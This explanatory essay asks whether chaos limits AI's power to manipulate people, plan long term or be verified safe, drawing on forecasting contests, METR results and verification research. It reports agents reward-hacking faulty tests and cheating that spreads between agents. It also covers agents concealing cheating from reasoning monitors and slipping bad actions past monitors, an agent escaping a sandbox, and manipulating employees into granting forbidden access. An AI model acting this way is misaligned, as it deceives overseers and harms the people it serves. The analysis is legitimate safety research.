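If Heninger and Johnson are right about the brain, no AI could plan a conversation today that would make a chosen person think a particular sequence of thoughts next week. AI Impacts adds that fully controlling a brain would take corrections more than once a second, some at microscopic scale inside the brain. A manipulator who only wants a signature or a password needs less control, because many trains of thought can end in the same action and the manipulator can adjust to each reply. Success with any particular person is still uncertain, though, and the experiments give little reason to think AI can make it reliable.

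Uncertainty about each person matters much less when large numbers of people are involved. Suppose a conversation with an AI raises the chance that someone signs a petition from 30 to 50 per cent. Whether any one person signs is then as uncertain as a coin toss. But if 10,000 people have the conversation and decide independently, the number of signatures will almost certainly be within 150 of 5,000, about 2,000 more than without the AI.

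A manipulator may also need only one person out of many, and any of them might do. If each of 100 employees has an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing to give an AI forbidden access, the chance that at least one agrees is 63 per cent. Chaos might make it impossible to predict which employee will agree, but this wouldn't protect the company.

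## Long-term plans in business and politics

A plan for a company or a country can take decades to produce results, and its success depends on many people whose individual choices nobody can predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence gives little advantage in this kind of planning. They concluded that an AI with long-term goals would probably not dominate people who had their own AI tools.

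### Why intelligence might matter less for long-term goals

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they argue against the scenario in which AI systems with their own goals take control from humanity.

They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, even if the bridge will stand for a century, because other engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

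They argue that AI could take control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals existed and were far more useful, in several important fields, than any AI with only short-term goals. Otherwise people could keep up by using short-term AI to do research, write software and defend their computers.

Barak and Edelman think people could keep up with AI mainly because processing more information gives less of an advantage over longer horizons. They expect business and politics, where large numbers of unpredictable people interact, to resemble the weather, where beyond some point even the best model predicts no better than a simple rule.

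They call these systems "chaotic" but say in a footnote that they don't mean it in the full formal sense. They also give no rate at which errors grow in business or politics, so we can't tell from the argument whether intelligence stops helping after six months or 20 years.

### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely.

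In the first company, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains the benefit in terms people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive makes the decision and checks whether market share rises.

Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy is too complicated to explain. They compare it to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The individual steps may bring no measurable progress, and the company benefits only if it sticks with the strategy, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, or that such strategies work in the real world, where surprises make long chains of moves and countermoves much less useful than in chess.

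They are probably right about the strategies. If a plan needs 20 independent steps to go right and each has a 90 per cent chance, the whole plan succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time.

But this is an unusually bad way for an AI to run a company. It could instead set measurable targets, check them every day and change course when results fall short, as good human executives do, while also reading every contract and customer complaint. Barak and Edelman argue that nothing in deep learning's successes so far supports the idea of an AI that manages like a human but with superhuman intuition. But an AI wouldn't need special intuition to read more and react faster.

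Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a human working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. They presume that the human would now be superfluous. Business, unlike chess, involves luck and hidden information, so human executives may stay useful for much longer. But a human chief executive helps only as long as overruling the AI advisers improves decisions more often than it worsens them.

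### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues collected on Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test at their army examination.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
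| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman think politicians and chief executives make the longest-range decisions. These leaders score lower than doctors and economists. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

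Doctors average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so by that standard intelligence isn't the key to medicine either. The chief executives' scores also rise with company size, and those at the largest companies score almost as high as the lawyers. If larger companies require longer-range decisions involving more people, the argument implies the opposite.

A more basic problem is that the table shows who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps people do it well. Medical schools select students largely on academic results, while voters choose politicians for many other reasons. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma, would also explain the scores. A better study would compare how well more and less intelligent leaders perform in similar jobs. Even that would cover only the human range of intelligence, and an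 AI might be far outside it.

The division of jobs is also doubtful. One reader of the essay objected that scientists pursue long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

### How small advantages add up

Barak and Edelman argue that the best available long-range predictions come from simple rules that need only limited skill. Heninger replied for AI Impacts that good rules can be hard to find and use, even where extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. AI Impacts adds that the difficulty of a prediction doesn't depend only on how far ahead it looks, because some systems are more chaotic or complex than others. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but traders struggle to predict share prices even a week ahead.

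AI Impacts concludes that an AI's advantage in long-term planning may be smaller than people expect, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero. A small advantage can be enough if the AI can use it repeatedly, even without predicting events ten years ahead. Suppose two companies compete for a series of equally valuable contracts, and one has a 55 per cent chance of winning each. That company has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of the first 101 contracts, and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of the first 1,001.

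Another reader argued that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. They don't have to show this, since they claim only that their conclusion is likely. But the objection shows why an argument about the typical long-range plan can't rule out an exceptional one.

Barak and Edelman's best answer is that the human-led company has AI too, so the AI-led company can't win just by having better engineers or analysts when both can use the same ones. It might still win by acting sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for a person to read the analysis and approve the decision. Speed seems to have given AI its advantage over expert debaters in persuasion, and it could matter just as much in setting prices or answering a competitor's offer.

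### When a distant forecast is worth having

A planner who can change course may not need distant forecasts. *Prediction*, by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2018), models the value of such forecasts.

The decision-maker in their model chooses a number X in each period, such as how much warehouse space to rent. The ideal amount for that period, θ, changes for reasons outside the decision-maker's control. The cost in each period is

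½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

The first term is the cost of having the wrong amount of space, and the second is the cost of changing it, scaled by the constant α. Because the change is squared, one large change costs more than several small ones of the same total size, which makes early warning valuable. The decision-maker also multiplies the weight on costs by a factor β, slightly below 1, with each successive period.

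If the ideal amount shifts permanently, the best response is to close the gap gradually, leaving a fraction a of it after each period:

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ)

If β = 0.95 and α = 3, which Millner and Heyen regard as a fairly large cost of change, then a is about 0.58. Consider a company that rents 100 units of space and will need 200 from a certain year onwards. If it finds out only at the start of that year, it should expand to 142 units that year, 167 the next and 181 the year after. With a year's notice, it should begin by expanding to 123 the year before.

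Notice saves money, but each extra year saves much less than the one before. In the model, m years' notice achieves a fraction 1 − (a²β)ᵐ of the largest possible saving:

| Notice | Total cost (no notice = 100) | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% |
| 1 year | 77 | 68% |
| 2 years | 69 | 90% |
| 4 years | 66 | 99% |
| 10 years | 66 | almost 100% |

A perfect forecast ten years ahead is therefore worth hardly more to this company than one four years ahead. But if changes were ten times as expensive, the company would achieve 77 per cent of the possible saving with four years' notice and 98 per cent with ten.

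Real forecasts are uncertain, and forecasters keep updating them. In Millner and Heyen's full model, the decision-maker therefore receives a new set of uncertain forecasts each period, covering all future periods. Millner and Heyen then ask how the decision-maker would divide a fixed total amount of precision among forecasts at different distances. The decision-maker gives most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to those more than ten periods ahead, even when changes are expensive and the distant future is far more uncertain than the near future. Errors in a long-range forecast matter less because the decision-maker will receive a better forecast before the event.

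This supports Barak and Edelman's view that elaborate predictions of the distant future are worth little. But it weakens their conclusion, because an AI could pursue a long-term goal through a series of short-term decisions, and they expect AI to be strongest at short-term work.

Some decisions can't be corrected once they are made. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops halfway through the season if the weather is bad. An AI planning to seize power might face the same constraint if people would shut it down after one failed attempt. It could gather information and revise its plan beforehand, but it would have to get the decisive step right the first time.

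In the model, the decision-maker also has no effect on the conditions it is trying to predict. Millner and Heyen say that their conclusions therefore apply better to individuals and firms than to actors large enough to change their surroundings. A government that starts a war changes what other governments do, and so would an AI that openly challenged human control. Such an actor may face more uncertainty because others respond to it, or less because it can restrict their options.

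### Forecasting months and decades ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock produced the best-known evidence that people forecast less accurately the further ahead they look. In a study that began in the 1980s, 284 experts forecast political and economic events. They beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years.

In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock's best forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. Skill roughly tripled how far ahead they could predict, but this comparison covers less than a year.

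How quickly accuracy falls also depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Planners may therefore be able to make useful forecasts decades ahead about things that change slowly. For example, the people who will be 40 in 30 years have already been born, which helps a government plan its pensions.

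AI has recently caught up with very good human forecasters on near-term questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

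Other contests suggest similar progress. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that no AI had won before.

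Some people also report that AI has made large profits from its forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) cites a company founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes such reports, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

All these results concern the near future. The summer contest between bots and professionals used questions from May to August 2026, and Wilson published the results on 1 December, so no scored question can have been about events more than about seven months ahead. The autumn season of the Metaculus cup runs from 28 August to 1 January, with new questions every week (Metaculus, 2026). AI could win every such contest and still be no better than people at predicting the world 20 years from now.

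In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In their view, much of the remaining error in such forecasts comes from the events themselves being hard to predict, so a more capable forecaster could do little better.

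The 2026 results don't settle this. If people are already near the skill ceiling, AI should level off at about the professionals' score, and the change between spring and summer was consistent with that because it was too small to be statistically significant. But the bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap within about a year, and they may have been passing the professionals' level when Metaculus measured them. A growing lead over teams of professionals in the next few seasons would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

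### Long tasks and distant consequences

AI can also now complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. This is different from a prediction horizon.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

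AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, according to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the AI doesn't work for 27 hours on such a task.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. For AIs, going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

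Barak and Edelman's argument depends less on how long a task takes than on how long its consequences take to appear. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a computer can check in minutes, while a chief executive may decide in an afternoon to buy a competitor and not learn for five years whether it was a mistake. METR's tasks can be long, but evaluators can judge the result when the AI has finished. These tasks are more like designing a bridge than setting a ten-year company strategy, so success at them fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI will excel at engineering.

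AI models perform worse on tasks where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year ago models were "clearly below the bar".

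AI also does less well on ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate extrapolated from METR's results, which was that models could handle tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which implies real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

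Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, because METR's figure of 27 hours is based on a success rate of only 50%. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. But there is other evidence of a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

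### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Barak and Edelman's argument also relied on how developers trained AI at the time. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. That description is out of date, since Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with driving AI's gains in coding and mathematics.

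They had a mathematical reason to expect slow progress. Suppose an AI receives a reward only after a long series of actions, and each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. The AI will reach a reward that is 100 actions away in 37 per cent of attempts, but one that is 1,000 actions away in only about one attempt in 23,000, so it will have almost no successes to learn from.

The arithmetic is correct, but the chance of a dead end isn't fixed. A model that has learned from a lot of text starts with a good idea of what to try, and it can often notice a mistake and undo it. If it cuts the chance of a dead end to 0.1 per cent per action, it will complete 37 per cent of 1,000-action attempts. Developers can also restart a programming task from the same point as often as they like. Barak and Edelman thought the real world would lack this advantage of games, but much valuable work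 happens on computers that developers can reset.

Their point still applies to long-term strategy. A company can't repeat the same decade a thousand times to find out which strategy works best. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is still harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Developers could train an AI on a simulated economy instead, but the AI might learn strategies that work only because of errors in the simulation.

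Barak and Edelman also expected developers to train powerful AI systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. They argued that such systems were unlikely to develop far-reaching goals, because an AI rewarded for each task separately has no reason to sacrifice one reward for later ones. Developers still train models to predict the next word, but they now also reward them for completing long tasks. A day-long programming task is still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, so this doesn't refute them. But they thought shorter training horizons made far-reaching plans less likely, so their argument becomes less reassuring as the tasks get longer.

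### AI agents running a shop

A few experiments have put AI in charge of a real business. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money.

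Later in 2025 the companies tried again with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The AI did better with a simple rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. When Wall Street Journal journalists tested a similar system in their office, they persuaded it to give away most of its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

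These early failures had little to do with chaos. A competent human shopkeeper would have avoided most of them, and the models were much less capable than those of late 2026. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how well any AI could run a business.

Running a shop is also an easy test of long-term planning, even over many months, because sales figures show within days whether a price was wrong and the manager can change it right away. A trial closer to Barak and Edelman's thought experiment would include decisions that take years to pay off, such as signing a long lease or developing a new product. It would compare an AI manager with human managers who had the same AI tools, across enough companies to tell skill from luck.

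## Keeping AI agents within predictable limits

The people who let an AI run an office shop did not foresee that it would sell metal cubes at a loss, but the shop was so small that it could lose only a little money. Engineers deliberately set similar limits on what an unstable machine can do, instead of predicting its exact path. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to limit this way because both the agents and their surroundings are hard to predict in detail. An agent, unlike an aircraft, may also be able to work out how its controller operates.

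### Smooth averages and uneven abilities

One of the most predictable things about AI models is how well they predict text. Developers first train a language model to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

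Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers make models larger. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use this curve to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

But even a smooth trend can suddenly change. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated progress in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the acceleration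 is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a particular model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Such predictions are difficult partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model's error rate per step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 0.2 per cent, its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 8 per cent to 61 per cent and then to 90 per cent.

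Another difficulty is that developers continue training models after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The rate at which overall capability scores rise can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

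### How consistent are a model's mistakes?

A model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, because it chooses its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error comes entirely from bias and the second's entirely from variance.

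Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They were interested in it because an AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have large bias, while an AI that failed through unpredictable accidents would have large variance.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance across attempts. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

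Hard questions take longer, which might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A rise doesn't mean that larger models were more erratic overall, because error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20, its error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent even though its total error has fallen by 70 per cent. The models tested were well behind the best ones of late 2026.

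Hägele and colleagues measured the scatter among random attempts, not how fast a tiny difference grows, so their results do not show that AI models are chaotic. They expect variance to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, but this growth need not be exponential. If independent random errors add together, 100 steps produce only about ten times the typical error of one step. To look for chaos, researchers could switch off the random choices, start two runs from very slightly different states and track how far apart they drift.

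Averaging several attempts reduces variance. In a test with one OpenAI model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If an error of 100 consists of 36 from bias and 64 from variance, averaging 16 attempts reduces the variance to 4 and the total error to 40.

This is harder to do with actions, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Several copies of an agent could vote before any acted, but voting would not correct a mistake they all made.

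### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that see one another's work may come to share mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

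When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

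Seeing a cheat had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied widely by model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

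Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

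Copying from the planted agent probably explains only part of the early cheating. That agent had six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 agents free to choose (11 per cent) cheated early on. Failure may also have encouraged cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record.

The spread of cheating looks more like an epidemic than chaos. Vaid counted how many agents cheated, but did not start two networks in almost the same state and measure how quickly they diverged. The experiments do show that statistics about agents working alone can be a poor guide to how they will behave in a group.

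Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them.

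Someone running a group of agents might therefore do better to hide rejected work than to just label it. But every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents might behave differently on other kinds of work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want mathematical proof that an AI will stay within safe limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. A safety specification defines what must not happen. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

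Suppose an AI operates the gates of a reservoir. The world model describes how quickly rivers can fill the reservoir and how quickly the gates can empty it. The specification requires the water to stay below 40 metres. The verifier checks a proof that the AI will always open the gates early enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. It does not have to be complete. For the reservoir, an upper limit on how fast the rivers can flow may be enough, without a rain forecast.

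One way to verify a plan is to calculate every state the system could reach and check that all of them are acceptable. In a chaotic system, this works only for a short time. Suppose the specification requires the system to stay within 1 unit of its desired state. If the starting state is uncertain by 0.001 and errors double at each step, the uncertainty is 0.512 after nine steps and 1.024 after ten, when the verifier can no longer rule out a violation.

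Overestimating the uncertainty to be safe shortens the forecast further. If the verifier adds 10 per cent at every step, the range exceeds the limit after nine steps instead of ten. In a real chaotic system the range would eventually stop growing, but by then it might include every state the system ever reaches.

An invariant set avoids this problem, because the verifier has to check only one step. Suppose a controller measures x with an error e of at most 0.2, then pushes the system by −2 times the reading. An outside disturbance w of at most 0.3 also acts on the system. Then

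next x = 2x − 2(x + e) + w = w − 2e

The doubled x cancels out, so the next x is at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 from zero. A system that starts between −1 and 1 is therefore still in that range one step later, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof guarantees that x will never leave the permitted range, but it doesn't predict where in the range x will be.

Engineers often write such a proof with a barrier function, a quantity B that is zero or negative inside the permitted region and positive outside it. Here they could use B = x² − 1. The verifier has to show that no step can raise B from zero or below to above zero. This B is at most 0.49 − 1 = −0.51 after each step. Knill's bound on Lorenz's fluid has the same form, with B = V − 33,500.

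The guarantee fails if the engineer's assumptions are wrong. If the strongest possible push were 1.2, a system at x = 1 could move to 2 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.1. A measurement error of 0.4 could also take it to 1.1. If a disturbance stronger than 0.6 has up to a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, the verifier can only give an upper limit on the probability of failure. With one step per second, that limit is about 8.6 per cent a day.

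Programmers can limit some of what an AI agent does without predicting its behaviour. Suppose a separate payment program refuses any purchase that would take an agent's total spending above £500. The total will then stay within £500, whether the agent is honest, erratic or hostile. But the limit doesn't control what the agent buys, and £500 is enough to buy something dangerous.

### Can anyone model people and societies?

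Programmers can define spending in a few lines of code, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm to a person or a society. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that there is nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect good enough data about initial conditions to prove strong guarantees for AI in the real world.

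The lack of rules is the more serious objection. An invariant set can work with rough measurements, as the example with an error of 0.2 shows. But the proof needs a correct limit on everything that could disturb the system, and nobody knows such a limit for a human body or an economy.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a full model of the body would also have to include quantum chemistry.

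Overestimating what could happen compensates for some of this ignorance. For example, an engineer can make a bridge stronger than necessary without modelling its atoms. But a cautious model of how someone might react to an email would have to include almost any reaction, including harmful ones, so the verifier would block nearly every email.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, a supporter of formal verification replied that engineers should design systems they can prove safe. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can choose to write programs whose behaviour is easy to check.

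This reply also weakens Young's argument in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Designers need to solve only the cases they choose. But designers can't choose the people an AI will deal with, so the reply doesn't solve the problem of modelling them.

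The same supporter expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD around 2026, and safety applications to multiply once it could. AI has reached that level, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows. The harder problem now is to describe the world and what safety means accurately enough for a proof to be useful. Another commenter favours programs that carry proofs of their own properties, but called the proposals Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

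The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first led. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields.

ARIA (2025) then dropped plans to fund a dedicated team for the machine-learning abilities the programme needed, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of them soon. It put more effort instead into the tools for writing models and proofs. Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift towards practical uses, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

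ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA changed its plans because AI was improving quickly, so the change alone does not prove the critics right. But the new projects largely avoid the critics' main objection, because engineers write the rules that a program or chip follows.

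Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says it can't replace other work on AI safety. Verified software could make it harder for an AI to bypass its controls, but wouldn't determine what the AI should be allowed to do.

### When the system can model its controller

Safeguards that work well against accidents, as an autopilot does against gusts of wind, may fail against an AI agent, because the agent might study them to find their weaknesses.

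Suppose three monitors each miss one bad action in ten, independently of one another. All three would miss the same action only one time in a thousand, which is good protection against random mistakes. But if an agent could think of 3,000 different bad actions and predict which ones the monitors would miss, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that got past all three.

Training can produce a similar effect even if an AI has no plan to deceive anyone. Vaid describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. The training made the monitor less reliable by rewarding cheats it missed.

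An invariant set offers better protection because its proof doesn't assume that disturbances are random. In the worked example, x stays within its limits even if an opponent who understands the controller chooses every disturbance and measurement error, as long as the disturbances stay within 0.3 and the errors within 0.2. To push x outside its limits, the opponent has to break one of these assumptions, perhaps by tampering with a sensor.

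Anyone relying on such a proof for an AI agent must therefore protect the sensors, actuators and verifier from the agent. Current safeguards are not always good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

### Narrow tasks, short tasks and gradual release

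Developers can make an AI easier to control by giving it a narrower job. The network that held the plasma in place on EXL-50U could change only the voltage on one coil, so engineers could list everything it might do. A general-purpose agent with access to email, a bank account and the internet has far too many possible actions to list.

Narrow instructions are not enough to keep an AI agent within predictable limits unless its powers are also narrow. Many of Vaid's agents cheated on a specific programming task despite a rule against cheating. Operators can control such agents more reliably by limiting which files they can change and who uses their code. But a narrow AI is less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to give their agents more freedom.

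Short tasks give the operator more opportunities to correct mistakes. Suppose an agent works for 24 hours without a check. If independent random errors add up, its typical error at the end is about five times what it was after the first hour. If the error instead doubles every hour, it ends up more than eight million times what it was after the first hour. Hourly checks help in both cases, but far more in the second. Hägele and colleagues' results don't show which case better describes AI agents.

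Starting each task with a fresh agent may also stop bad behaviour from carrying over. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem where no cheat was visible. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the rate was 39 per cent.

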